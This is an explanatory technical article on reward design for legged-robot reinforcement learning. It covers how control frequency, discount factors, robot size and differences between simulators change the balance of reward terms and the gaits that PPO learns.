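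The closest observation comes from Sabatini and colleagues' comparison of PPO and SAC. Their SAC policies matched or exceeded PPO's returns, but on some tasks, notably with the G1, a high return did not always mean natural movement. They reported no gait measurements. Their SAC runs also used a discount factor of 0.97 instead of PPO's 0.99, which shortens the effective horizon from two seconds to about 0.7 seconds, so entropy was not the only difference between the SAC and PPO runs.

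A test of scale, in which every reward is multiplied by a constant c, would need to divide the final returns by c before comparing them. Otherwise, an unchanged gait would appear 50 times better at c = 50. The test would also need a control at c = 50 in which the critic predicts returns divided by 50 and the code multiplies those predictions by 50 before computing advantages. If, across enough seeds, the gait differed from the c = 1 gait in the ordinary c = 50 runs but not in the control, the critic would be responsible.

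## What does multiplying rewards by the timestep fix, and what does it miss?

At a fixed control frequency, multiplying every reward by dt only changes the overall scale, so the ranking of gaits stays the same. The multiplication matters when a designer tunes weights at one control frequency and then trains at another. Frequencies differ widely between projects. According to *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2022), most policies that output joint positions run at 20 to 100 Hz, while the paper's own policy, which outputs torques, runs at 200 Hz.

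The examples below move a reward configuration from 50 Hz to 200 Hz, which cuts dt from 0.02 to 0.005 seconds.

### From reward per second to reward per step

Suppose a walking robot earns reward continuously, at a rate of r(s) per second at time s. Its discounted return is then

G = ∫ e^(−s/T) r(s) ds,

where T is the time horizon in seconds. A program that evaluates the reward once per control step can approximate this integral with a row of rectangles, each dt wide. This is a Riemann sum:

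G ≈ Σₖ γᵏ r(k dt) dt, with γ = e^(−dt/T).

The dt in timestep scaling is the width of the rectangle. In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) derive the same two adjustments, multiplying the reward by dt and making the discount factor depend on dt. Timestep scaling multiplies the reward by dt but does not adjust the discount factor.

Multiplying rewards by the timestep and adjusting γ for the timestep keeps the discounted return nearly the same when the control frequency changes. For a constant reward of 1 per second, the return is 2.000 at 50 Hz with γ = 0.99, and 1.992 at 200 Hz with the equivalent γ.

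*An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) points out a small remaining mismatch. A robot receives the reward for a step at the end of that step, but the usual return gives the first reward full weight, as if it came at the start. When dt is constant, correcting this multiplies the whole return by γ, which can't change the best policy, but the correction can matter when dt varies, for example because of communication delays. In tests on a simulated servo arm with irregular control intervals, it sometimes improved returns considerably, and it never reduced them when learning rates were well tuned both with and without the correction.

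### How the codebases apply it

Codebases in the legged_gym family multiply each reward weight by the timestep, dt, once before training starts. Rofunc, a robot-learning library with its own copy of an ANYmal walking task, uses the same loop to do this. LeggedGym-Ex advises users to set each weight as if the timestep were one second.

In Isaac Lab's H1 training log, the entry for the termination penalty, whose weight is −200, is −0.2. Without multiplication by the timestep, it would have been −10.

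mjlab multiplies each term by dt at every control step and has a setting for this, scale_rewards_by_dt, which is on by default. A comment in the source code of mjlab advises switching it off for algorithms that expect unscaled rewards. According to the documentation of mjlab, a task has the same expected episode return at 50 Hz as at 200 Hz when the setting is on. LeggedGym-Ex's guide similarly describes the scaled rewards as independent of the timestep.

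### Which timestep?

The dt in the reward is the control timestep, not the physics timestep. Many codebases call the number of physics steps per action the decimation.

| Example | Physics timestep | Physics steps per action | Control timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| legged_gym | 5 ms | 4 | 20 ms |
| mjlab's documented example | 2 ms | 10 | 20 ms |
| Solo12 robot | 1 ms | 10 | 10 ms |
| The 200 Hz case here | 5 ms | 1 | 5 ms |

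The Solo12 figures come from *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The robot's spring-and-damper controller recalculates the torques ten times between one policy action and the next.

The first two rows of the table have the same reward multiplier, 0.02, but the simulated robot may move differently in the second because the simulator resolves contacts in smaller steps. The last row uses the same physics as the first but changes the multiplier and how often the policy acts.

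A designer can easily change both by accident. For example, cutting the physics timestep from 5 to 1.25 ms for accuracy while leaving the decimation at 4 makes the policy run at 200 Hz. The name "dt" adds to the confusion because an example in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot* uses it for the physics timestep of 0.005 seconds, while the reward code uses it for the control timestep.

In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2023) warn that changing the physics timestep can change a simulation's behavior even under the same actions. To study control frequency, they kept the physics timestep fixed and changed only how many physics steps each action lasted.

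### The same motion at 50 and 200 Hz

mjlab's claim about returns is correct for terms that describe a rate, but several common terms don't. The table below takes the A1 from the earlier worked example, with a 0.6-second stride and four landings after 0.3 seconds in the air, and adds the H1's termination penalty. It assumes that the robot's body moves in exactly the same way at both frequencies. All the figures include the weights and the multiplication by dt.

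| Term | 50 Hz | 200 Hz | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking, per second | +0.852 | +0.852 | 1 |
| Squared torque, per second | −0.060 | −0.060 | 1 |
| Foot air time, per second | −0.027 | −0.007 | 1/4 |
| Termination, per fall | −4 | −1 | 1/4 |
| Action rate per second, smooth actions | −0.030 | −0.002 | 1/16 |
| Action rate per second, independent noise | −0.030 | −0.030 | 1 |

Multiplying by the timestep makes the tracking reward per step a quarter as large at 200 Hz as at 50 Hz, but there are four times as many steps, so the total per second stays the same. A fall is penalized on only one step at either rate, so its penalty shrinks to a quarter. At a tracking reward of 1 per second, a fall cancels four seconds of perfect tracking at 50 Hz but only one second at 200 Hz. Changing the termination weight from −200 to −800 at 200 Hz would restore the balance.

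The shrinking penalty also affects the training log. If every H1 episode ended in a fall, the termination entry would be −0.05 at 200 Hz instead of −0.2, which a reader could easily mistake for an improvement.

Switching off scale_rewards_by_dt does not help, because the balance between the terms stays the same. Without it, the penalty for a fall is still 200 at 200 Hz, but the reward for perfect tracking is 200 per second, compared with 50 per second at 50 Hz, so a fall again cancels one second of tracking.

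Like the termination penalty, the air-time term shrinks because it contributes only at single moments, when a foot touches down. The H1 configuration reproduced by Modulabs avoids this with a version for two-legged robots that acts as a rate, which timestep scaling preserves. It gives a reward on every control step while exactly one foot is on the ground, and the amount depends on how long the feet have been in their current state, up to 0.4 seconds.

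Control frequency can also change how many swings are detected in the same shuffling motion. LeggedGym-Ex's code starts timing a swing only after two successive control steps without contact. If a foot bounces off the ground for 15 ms, at most one control step falls within the bounce at 50 Hz, so the code ignores it. At 200 Hz, three control steps fall within it, so the code treats the bounce as a very short swing and penalizes it.

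### The action-rate penalty

Isaac Lab, mjlab and LeggedGym-Ex calculate the action-rate term by squaring the change in action between steps, without first dividing it by dt. If the actions follow a smooth curve, shortening the timestep from 20 ms to 5 ms cuts the change per step to about a quarter and its square to about a sixteenth. Multiplying the reward by dt only offsets the fourfold increase in steps per second, so the penalty per second also falls to about a sixteenth.

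By contrast, if each action has its own independent random error with standard deviation σ, the mean squared difference between successive errors is 2σ², however close together the actions are. During training, PPO adds this kind of noise to explore. For the A1's 12 joints, a standard deviation of 0.35 is enough to produce the action-rate value of 3 in the worked example.

At 200 Hz, the penalty on smooth changes in the robot's motion nearly disappears, while the penalty on exploration noise stays the same. Raising their shared weight sixteenfold would restore the penalty on smooth changes but make the penalty on noise sixteen times as large.

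Dividing the action difference by dt before squaring it has the same drawback. With the weight adjusted to match at 50 Hz, the penalty per second becomes:

| Actions | 50 Hz | 200 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| Independent noise | −0.030 | −0.480 |

A penalty of 0.48 would cancel more than half of the linear tracking reward and strongly push PPO to reduce its exploration noise, perhaps before the robot had learned a good gait.

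Another option is to compare each action with the one from 0.02 seconds earlier, which is four actions back at 200 Hz. Changing the timestep then doesn't change the penalty per second, whether the actions are smooth or independent noise. But a pattern that repeats every four actions gets no penalty, so the policy could vibrate the joints at 50 Hz. A small additional penalty on the difference between successive actions would discourage this.

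mjlab also offers a penalty on the second difference of the actions, which measures how abruptly their rate of change varies. For smooth actions, this penalty falls to 1/256 at 200 Hz. On the wheeled-legged Go2-W, cutting the weight on a similar penalty to a fifth was enough to turn a stepping gait into rolling. A change of control frequency could therefore affect the gait more than many deliberate changes of weight.

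### Checking a reward without retraining

A designer can test how a reward depends on control frequency by running a policy trained at 50 Hz in a 200 Hz environment, repeating each action four times and keeping the physics timestep at 5 ms. The robot should move as before, so any difference in a term's total comes from how the code computes the reward.

When actions are repeated, the action changes on only one step in four, by the same amount as before, so the action-rate penalty should fall to a quarter of its previous value in the test.

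Even the torque penalty may change slightly. At 50 Hz, these codebases evaluate the reward only after the last of the four physics steps. Under MushroomRL's torque formula, changing an action by 0.5 immediately changes the torque by 2.5 N·m, and the extra torque usually fades as the joint moves towards its target. A reward computed only at the end of the interval would therefore miss the largest torques, while one computed at 200 Hz would include them. Farrahi and Mahmood avoid this by adding up the rewards from every physics step between actions.

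### The discount factor sets a horizon in steps

PPO discounts reward per step, not per second. The time horizon is roughly dt/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 gives 2 seconds at 50 Hz but only 0.5 seconds at 200 Hz, less than one 0.6-second stride. To keep the horizon at 2 seconds, the designer needs

γ_new = 0.99^(0.005/0.02) = 0.9975.

This change interacts with the termination penalty. The table assumes a robot that earns 1 unit of reward per second until it falls.

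| | 50 Hz, γ = 0.99 | 200 Hz, γ = 0.99 | 200 Hz, γ = 0.9975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted future reward lost by falling | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Termination penalty | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total cost of falling now | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Weight of a penalty 1 second ahead | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

If γ stays at 0.99, the future reward and the penalty both shrink to a quarter, so their ratio stays the same. But rewards are now discounted faster per second, so a fall one second away counts for much less. Correcting only the discount factor fixes this, but the future reward lost in a fall plus the penalty then comes to half of what it was at 50 Hz. The designer needs to correct the termination weight as well.

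Timestep scaling keeps the size of discounted returns constant only if the designer also adjusts the discount factor γ as the frequency changes. If γ stays at 0.99 while the frequency rises, the typical return for this robot falls from 2 to 0.5 with scaling and stays at 100 without it. If the designer adjusts γ, the return stays at 2 with scaling and rises from 100 to 400 without it. mjlab's claim is about the undiscounted episode total, but the critic learns the discounted return.

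### Rollouts, advantages and exploration

Several other PPO settings are measured in steps. Rudin and colleagues' rollouts of 24 steps per robot cover 0.48 seconds at 50 Hz, or most of a stride, but only 0.12 seconds at 200 Hz. Restoring the original duration takes 96 steps and four times as much memory for the same number of robots.

If the number of updates stays at 1,500, each robot also gets less experience in total: 3 minutes at 200 Hz instead of 12.

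In the advantage calculation, λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 together give an effective span of about 17 steps, which is 0.34 seconds at 50 Hz but 0.08 seconds at 200 Hz. Raising γ and setting λ to 0.987 restores the span in seconds at 200 Hz, but a 24-step rollout would then be much shorter than the span, so the designer would also need to lengthen the rollout.

Exploration weakens at higher frequencies because independent random errors average out. Over a tenth of a second, a joint receives 5 errors at 50 Hz and 20 at 200 Hz. The standard deviation of their average is half as large at 200 Hz, so the leg will tend to stray less from its usual path, and the robot could take longer to try a different footfall pattern.

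*Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) also shows that the learning signal can become noisier as the timestep shrinks. It proves a lower bound on the variance of a basic policy-gradient estimate, for tasks whose outcome remains partly random even when the actions are known. The bound is proportional to 1/dt, so going from 50 to 200 Hz quadruples it. PPO uses a critic to reduce this variance, but Park, Kim and Kim expect the problem to remain if the learning rate and minibatch size stay the same.

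One solution is to repeat an action until the robot's state has changed by more than an amount that the policy chooses. With this method, the returns of PPO and two related algorithms were mostly insensitive to the timestep on eight simulated control tasks.

### When PPO's default settings fail

Farrahi and Mahmood tested PPO's usual settings on a simulated arm that reaches for a target. They fixed the physics timestep at 2 ms and varied the control timestep from 4 to 64 ms, with 30 runs at each control timestep. At 4 ms, the return was close to zero and the arm did not learn to reach. At longer timesteps, it learned slowly.

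They then scaled the batch and minibatch sizes in inverse proportion to the control timestep, so that each batch covered the same amount of time. The usual batch of 2,000 steps covers 32 seconds at 16 ms but only 8 seconds at 4 ms. With this change, PPO learned at every timestep they tried.

Adjusting γ and λ helped at timesteps longer than the original 16 ms, but at shorter ones it reduced returns for almost every batch size, perhaps because longer horizons made the gradient estimates noisier. Farrahi and Mahmood therefore recommend adjusting γ and λ only when the timestep gets longer. By that rule, a designer who goes from 50 to 200 Hz would keep γ at 0.99.

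This advice probably doesn't apply to walking, because the best horizon depends on the task. With SAC, the best γ for the reaching task at 16 ms was about 0.851, which corresponds to a horizon of 0.1 seconds. Lengthening a horizon that is already too long would make performance worse. On a second task, balancing a double pendulum, the best γ was 0.9987, or about 12 seconds. A walking robot needs to anticipate at least its next few footfalls, so 0.5 seconds could well be too short. For a gait controlled at 200 Hz, it would be reasonable to compare training with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9975.

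The failure at 4 ms may not carry over to legged robots either. Rudin and colleagues' 4,096 robots together provide about 33 minutes of experience per update at 50 Hz and 8 minutes at 200 Hz, far more than the 32 seconds that was enough for the arm. In massively parallel training, the short stretch of motion from each robot is more likely to cause problems than the total amount of data.

Farrahi and Mahmood also confirmed their batch-size rule on a real robot arm. When they cut the arm's control timestep from 40 to 10 ms, PPO did much worse with a batch of 400 steps but recovered its earlier performance with a batch of 1,600. Their experiments included no legged robots.

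### Evidence from legged robots

Tallec and colleagues included simulated walkers, but they studied DDPG and a related method instead of PPO. Both of the methods they studied estimate the value of each action. The shorter the timestep, the less any one action affects the return, and they prove that the differences between the actions' values vanish as dt approaches zero. Small errors in the estimates can then hide which action is best.

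On Ant and HalfCheetah, DDPG's returns fell as the timestep got shorter, even with an adjusted discount factor. Also multiplying the reward by the timestep and scaling the learning rate gave slightly worse results, so the theoretically correct reward scale doesn't guarantee better learning.

They also designed an algorithm that learns the differences between actions separately. It was fairly robust to the timestep on Ant and on BipedalWalker, a planar two-legged robot, but less clearly so on HalfCheetah. They suggest this is because HalfCheetah can get stuck in several poor ways of moving, such as walking on its head or its back. The timestep may therefore affect which motion a robot learns, but they measured returns over five runs and did not count how often each motion appeared.

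*RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) gives more direct evidence of failure to walk. Its policy sends instructions to a planner that computes the robot's motion, and the experiment varied how often the policy acted relative to the planner. Robots that had to step often stood still when this frequency was poorly chosen, but it made little difference for robots that could also roll on wheels. The plots show variation across 800 simulated environments, so they don't show how often the failure would recur with new training seeds. Changing the policy frequency can alter the robot's reaction time, the discount horizon and the balance of the reward, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

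*Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) trained simulated one-legged and two-legged robots at 3 to 20 Hz, with five runs per condition. It adjusted the discount factor to each frequency with the rule γ = 1 − dt/τ, where τ is a fixed time. For τ = 2 seconds, this rule gives the 0.99 and 0.9975 above. Every condition used the rule, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

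Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (*TARC*, 2025) let the policy choose how long to hold each action, and tested it on a real Unitree Go1 with a maximum control frequency of 50 Hz. To discourage frequent changes, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward each time the action changed. Penalties below 0.001 did not lower the control frequency, and with penalties above 0.01 the total reward stayed low throughout training. They used 0.005, which reduces the reward by 0.25 per second if the policy changes its action at every step. At a maximum of 200 Hz, the reduction would be 1.0 per second, so the penalty per second still depends on the timestep. They compared rewards and control frequencies across five seeds, but not footfalls, so it is unclear whether the robot used the same gait when it changed its action less often.

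## Why do weights tuned for one robot or simulator fail on another?

Reward weights have units, so a torque weight that suits a 12 kg robot can be far too large for a 50 kg one. Changing simulators can also upset the balance between reward terms, because it changes the torques and contact forces that the reward code reads, and sometimes the reward formulas as well.

### How reward terms grow with the robot

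Scaling every length of a robot by a factor L, with the same materials, multiplies its mass by L³. The torque that gravity puts on a joint is a weight times a horizontal distance, so it grows as L⁴, and squared torque grows as L⁸. Doubling every length therefore multiplies the squared torque by 256 when the robot stands in the same pose.

Terms that involve motion also depend on pace. Longer legs naturally swing more slowly, as longer pendulums do, and the time per swing grows as √L. If the larger robot moves through the same joint angles at this slower pace, the terms change as follows.

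| Quantity | Grows as | For a robot twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | L³ | × 8 |
| Squared joint torque | L⁸ | × 256 |
| Mechanical power | L^3.5 | × 11 |
| Walking speed, swing time | L^0.5 | × 1.4 |
| Squared joint acceleration | L⁻² | × 0.25 |
| Squared action change, at a fixed control timestep | L⁻¹ | × 0.5 |

With the same weights, the larger robot's torque penalty would be 256 times as large and its joint-acceleration penalty a quarter as large, so the ratio of the first to the second would rise by a factor of about 1,000. The tracking term's σ would also have to double for a proportionally equal speed error to score the same, because the square of that error grows in proportion to L.

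### Comparing the rule with real weights

The Unitree A1 weighs about 12 kg and has legs about 0.4 m long. Kim, Kim and Park (2023), in *Automated Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*, list ANYmal at 25 kg with 0.6 m legs. Neither robot is an exact enlargement of the other, so it is better to compare mass times leg length, which is proportional to the torque from gravity:

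(25 × 0.6) / (12 × 0.4) = 3.1

Squaring this gives 9.8, so ANYmal's torque weight should be about a tenth of the A1's. The estimate is rough, since using leg length alone gives a factor of 1.5⁸ = 26, and using the weight of newer ANYmal versions, about 50 kg, gives 39.

The table shows the main weights that Sabatini and colleagues took over from Isaac Lab's tasks.

| Term | ANYmal B and D | A1, Go1 and Go2 | H1 | G1 |
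|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Turn-rate tracking | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Squared torque | −1 × 10⁻⁵ | −2 × 10⁻⁴ | none | −1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Squared joint acceleration | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Action rate | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Foot air time | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Foot sliding | none | none | −0.25 | −0.1 |
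| Termination | none | none | −200 | −200 |

The A1's torque weight is 20 times ANYmal's, or 13 times if each is divided by its robot's linear tracking weight. Both ratios fall within the predicted range of 10 to 39.

This agreement may be a coincidence. The Go1 is about the same size as the A1, but MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Locomotion*, a training example for a different simulator, gives it a torque weight of −1 × 10⁻⁵. The example's tracking weights also match ANYmal's. MotrixLab's and Isaac Lab's torque weights for the Go1 therefore differ by a factor of 20, as do Isaac Lab's torque weights for the A1 and ANYmal. The two codebases' air-time weights for the Go1 differ by a factor of 100.

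In the worked example for the A1, the torque penalty is 0.060 with Isaac Lab's weight and 0.003 with MotrixLab's, while the tracking reward adds 1.278. Neither penalty is large enough to stop the robot from walking, so a designer can set the weight wrong by a factor of 20 and not notice it from the returns.

The scaling rule fails for the humanoids. The G1 weighs about 35 kg, and its thigh and shank together measure about 0.6 m. Scaling from the A1 gives a torque weight of about −1 × 10⁻⁵, but the weight in Isaac Lab is 70 times smaller. If each of the G1's 12 leg joints applied 30 N·m, the penalty would be 0.0016, compared with a reward of 1.0 for perfect linear velocity tracking. The torque term therefore has almost no effect on the G1, and the H1 task omits it.

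The humanoids' reward functions also include terms that the quadrupeds' lack, such as penalties for moving the arms and torso away from their default positions. Rescaling a quadruped's weights would not add these terms.

Sharing one set of weights among the A1, Go1 and Go2 is less surprising, because the Go2 weighs about 15 kg and the extra 3 kg raises squared torque by a factor of only 1.6. All three learned to track velocity with these weights, which is evidence that similar robots can share a reward configuration, although they may have used different gaits.

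### Two quadrupeds with different best weights

Kim and colleagues tuned the reward weights on speed tracking and torque for ANYmal and for a 260 kg quadruped of their own design, and the best pair of weights differed between the robots. They trained one policy in simulation for each pair and scored it on speed, tracking, torque and posture.

The search could have produced part of this difference. It covered seven torque weights between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻² on ANYmal, and four between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻² on the heavy robot. If the exponents were evenly spaced, the two sets shared only 10⁻², so the best torque weights would almost certainly have differed anyway.

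The heavy robot always learned to stand still when the tracking weight was at its lowest value, 2. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the large torque the robot needs to walk. But it stood still even with a torque weight of 10⁻²⁰, which makes the torque penalty negligible for any real motor. At least in that case, the reward's other terms or the difficulty of training such a heavy robot must have contributed.

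### What dimensionless terms would fix

A designer can remove the units by dividing each quantity by a natural unit for the robot. With m the robot's mass, l its leg length and g the gravitational acceleration, these units are:

- m g l for torque,
- m g for contact force,
- √(g l) for speed,
- √(l/g) for time,
- m g √(g l) for power.

For the A1, m g l is 47 N·m. Dividing the worked example's 5 N·m per joint by this gives 0.106, and the squares over 12 joints add up to 0.135. A weight of −0.44 then gives the original penalty of −0.060. On a 25 kg ANYmal, the same −0.44 is equivalent to a weight of −2 × 10⁻⁵ on torques in N·m, which is twice Isaac Lab's value.

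Natural units also matter for parameters inside a reward term. The usual air-time threshold of 0.5 seconds is 2.0 natural units of time for a robot with 0.6 m legs. The equivalent threshold is 0.41 seconds for the A1 and 0.25 seconds for a robot with 0.15 m legs.

An air-time threshold that is too long for the robot may explain a problem that a user described in *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*, an Isaac Lab discussion. The user's small quadruped walked without properly lifting its feet at an air-time weight of 0.125, the value Isaac Lab uses for ANYmal, and behaved strangely when the user raised the weight a lot. If the robot's natural swings last 0.25 seconds, a 0.5-second threshold penalizes every landing, and raising the weight increases the penalty, while a foot that never leaves the ground receives none. Lowering the threshold would then help more than raising the weight,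 though this explanation is untested.

Dividing by natural units doesn't remove differences in the robots' motors. Suppose two robots have the same mass and leg length, but one's motors can supply 20 N·m and the other's 40 N·m. They share natural units and so would get the same weights, but only the stronger robot could use a gait that needs 30 N·m at its knees. Dividing torque by each motor's limit instead would account for this, but for the same motion, the stronger robot's torque values would then be half the weaker robot's, and its squared-torque penalty a quarter. The trouble that Liang and colleagues had with the Go1's strong motors may be an example.

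Differences in leg geometry also remain. The torque at a supporting knee is roughly the load on the leg times the horizontal distance between the knee and the foot. A robot that stands with its knee 10 cm in front of its foot has 25 times the squared knee torque of one whose knee is 2 cm in front, even if the two have the same mass and leg length. Making the whole robot 50% larger would have about the same effect.

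The number of joints also matters, because most penalties are summed over the joints. Sabatini and colleagues list 19 controlled joints for the H1 and 37 for the G1, with the same action-rate weight for both robots. If every joint's action changed by the same amount, the G1's penalty would be nearly twice the H1's. The posture term in mjlab avoids this by averaging over the joints, but averaging makes each leg joint count for less on a robot with many finger joints.

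### Reusing weights on the same robot

Weights transfer more easily between tasks when the robot stays the same. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained the two-legged robot Cassie to walk, run and jump. For each skill, they used one set of weights while the robot learned a single task and a second set when they varied the commands and later the physics.

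The six sets of weights covered 12 reward terms, making 72 weights, of which 48 stayed at a common value. The torque weight, for example, was 3 in every set. Some of the other 24 changed a great deal. Within jumping, the weight on changes of action rose from 0 to 10, and the weight on body velocity rose from 0 to 12.5.

Two features of the reward make reuse easier. Every term has the form

exp(−α ‖u − v‖),

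where u is a measured quantity, v its target and α a constant that removes the units. Each term therefore lies between 0 and 1 whatever it measures. Li and colleagues also divide the weights by their sum, so an unchanged weight can still have a different influence. The torque weight of 3 accounts for between 3.2% and 4.5% of the maximum reward, depending on the other weights in the set.

On a heavier robot, the designer could keep the weight of 3 but would probably have to change α. One way to choose α would be to scale torque by m g l.

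Each skill also had a reference motion, and matching it accounted for 36% of the maximum reward at the shared weights. Episodes could end early if the feet strayed too far from their reference heights. The reference therefore determined much of the footfall pattern, so the other weights had less influence on it. Li and colleagues did not vary the weights, so their results are evidence that the same weights can be reused across skills on one robot, but not that changing the weights would have little effect.

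### Moving a policy or retraining it

The reward affects a policy only during training. If the robot falls when engineers run a trained policy in another simulator, changing the reward weights won't help unless they train the policy again.

NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases* lists several other reasons a policy can fail when moved from the older Isaac Gym to Isaac Sim. Isaac Gym orders the joints one limb at a time, while Isaac Sim orders them by their distance from the body, so all the hips come first. A policy trained with one order would send some knee commands to the hips in the other program. The two programs also have different default limits on joint speed, and only Isaac Sim applies angular damping by default.

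Different units can also cause problems. Isaac Sim's interface takes joint stiffness per degree, while Isaac Gym uses radians. A stiffness of 20 N·m per radian is 0.35 N·m per degree, so a user who copies the 20 from Isaac Gym into Isaac Sim makes the joint 57 times stiffer.

*Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Sim-to-Sim Transfer on Quadruped Robots* transfers a PPO policy for ANYmal-C from Isaac Lab to MuJoCo to study differences between the physics engines without the sensor noise of a real robot. Such an experiment can show whether a gait still works under different physics, but not which gait the same reward weights would produce after retraining in the new simulator.

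After retraining, the order of the joints no longer matters to the policy, because the new network learns whichever order it receives. But the order still matters if the reward code selects joints by number, since a penalty meant for the hips might apply to the knees.

The new physics also changes J, each gait's total for each reward term, which moves the boundaries between gaits. In the earlier invented example, the trot and the walk tie at an energy weight of 0.06/40 = 0.0015. Suppose landings are harder in a second simulator, so the trot uses 10 watts more. The gaits then tie at 0.06/50 = 0.0012. At a weight of 0.0014, the best gait is a trot in the first simulator and a walk in the second, although the reward configuration is identical.

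### Contacts, collisions and motors

Simulators differ in how they compute the force when a foot lands. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, so it can spread an impact over several physics steps. A landing that delivers 3 N·s of impulse produces an average force of 600 N if it lasts 5 milliseconds, but 150 N if it lasts 20 milliseconds.

A penalty on forces above a threshold can differ greatly between these two landings. Menlo's *Reward Design*, a guide to training the humanoid Asimov, uses a threshold of about 350 N and a weight of −0.0005. The shorter landing exceeds that threshold by 250 N, so it would incur a penalty of 250 × 0.0005 = 0.125 on that step, while the longer one would incur none. A policy could therefore learn to step gently in one simulator and stamp in the other, even though both landings deliver the same impulse.

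The effect of a contact penalty also depends on how the code reads contacts. Isaac Lab's contact penalties use the highest force in a short history of readings. If that history covers all four physics steps between actions, the code detects a knee tapping the ground even if the tap lasts only one step. A port that reads only the latest force would miss three quarters of these taps, weakening the penalty even though its weight is unchanged.

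A simulator's collision settings determine which contacts can happen. The Go2 example in Genesis' *Training a locomotion policy with RL* turns off collisions between the robot's own parts and limits the number of colliding pairs to 20, partly to save memory. Because the legs can pass through each other, a self-collision penalty like Menlo's, which has a weight of −1.0, would have no effect in this example, and the robot might learn a gait that is impossible on hardware. The example uses the same spring and damper settings (20 and 0.5) as MushroomRL's A1 task, so two tasks can share a motor rule and still differ in their contacts.

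Motor models affect the torque penalty directly. For an explicit actuator, Isaac Lab computes the torque and passes it to the physics engine, but for an implicit actuator, the engine applies the spring-and-damper rule itself. According to a caution in the source code, Isaac Lab cannot retrieve the applied torque from the engine in the implicit case. Any torque penalty then depends on an estimate, which can differ from the torque that moved the joint, for example when a foot hits the ground.

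### Terms with the same name

Two frameworks can use the same name for a reward term but compute it differently. Isaac Lab and mjlab both have a term named joint_torques_l2, but Isaac Lab squares joint torques, while mjlab squares actuator forces. The two are equal if each motor acts directly on its joint. If the robot model includes a gear ratio of 10 between motor and joint, the joint torque is ten times the actuator force, so the same weight gives a penalty 100 times smaller in mjlab.

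Formulas can also differ within one codebase. In the H1 configuration that Modulabs reproduce, the tracking term track_lin_vel_xy_exp has the same name as a general Isaac Lab function but calls a different one. The function it calls measures velocity in a level frame that turns with the robot, whereas the general function measures it along the axes of the robot's body, which tilt when the robot leans.

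If a robot moves at the commanded 1 m/s while leaning forward 30 degrees, the level version of the velocity reward gives it a perfect score of 1. The body-axis version measures its speed as 0.87 m/s and gives it 0.93. The body-axis version therefore slightly rewards staying upright, so a designer who switches to the level version might need a stronger posture penalty to get the same gait.

Migration guides mostly cover the structure of the configuration, which is the easier part. mjlab's *Migrating from Isaac Lab* describes the move as "mostly mechanical" for people who know Isaac Lab's interface, and says the biggest change is in configuration style. UniLab's *Task Config Translation Cheatsheet* matches setting names in Isaac Lab and legged_gym to those in UniLab, another training framework. A table like this helps users put a weight in the right place, but they still have to compare the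 reward formulas.

UniLab replaces Isaac Lab's PhysX engine with MuJoCo or Motrix but includes the PPO code from RSL-RL, according to UniLab's *Migrating from Isaac Lab*. Using the same version of the learning code with the same settings rules it out as a cause when the gait changes.

The physics is easier to check when both frameworks use the same engine. RoboVerse's *mjlab integration (MuJoCo backend)* describes a port whose first goal is to reproduce the same trajectory from the same robot model and control inputs. Once the trajectories match, both reward functions receive identical states, so any remaining difference in reward must come from their code. PhysX and MuJoCo will not produce identical trajectories, but an engineer can still record states, torques and contact forces in one simulator and pass them to both versions of the reward. This separates differences in the formulas from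 differences in the physics before any retraining.

### A port that changed the reward

According to its guide, Menlo started with reward terms from open-source humanoid projects, especially those for Booster's robots, and adapted them to Asimov, which has a narrow stance and limited ankle movement.

The changes included stronger penalties on body rotation and angular momentum, because a narrow stance makes sideways balance harder. Menlo also set a separate tolerance for each joint in the posture term, from 0.5 for the knee down to 0.12 for ankle roll. If the term squares the error divided by the tolerance, as mjlab's does, the same deviation counts 17 times as much for ankle roll as for the knee. A tolerance can therefore act like a weight, although it doesn't appear in the list of weights. Menlo also left out the clock signal that some projects use to set the stepping rhythm, so that the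 robot could find a gait suited to its legs.

The resulting weights are very different from Isaac Lab's for the G1. Both reward linear tracking with a weight of 1.0, but Menlo's torque weight, −2 × 10⁻⁴, is about 1,300 times larger in magnitude. It is the same as Isaac Lab's value for the A1, a 12 kg quadruped. Copying a torque weight from another humanoid is therefore not much safer than copying one from a quadruped.

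Menlo gives a hardware reason for each change but reports no training runs comparing the old and new weights, so the port doesn't isolate a single cause. According to the guide, reward changes alone did not make the policy work on the real robot. It worked only after the actuator model, timing and observations matched the hardware more closely.

*Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotion*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a less successful port. The user copied the A1 configuration to a home-built robot dog called Botzo. The robot moved its legs wildly and hit the ground almost at once, and the average episode length fell to nearly zero. The reward weights could be responsible, but so could the starting pose, the motor stiffness or the collision model.

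A sensible first step for Botzo would be to test whether the robot can hold its starting pose with constant joint targets, because this test involves no reward. For Asimov, training with the original and adapted rewards under both the old and new actuator models would have shown how much of the improvement came from the weights.

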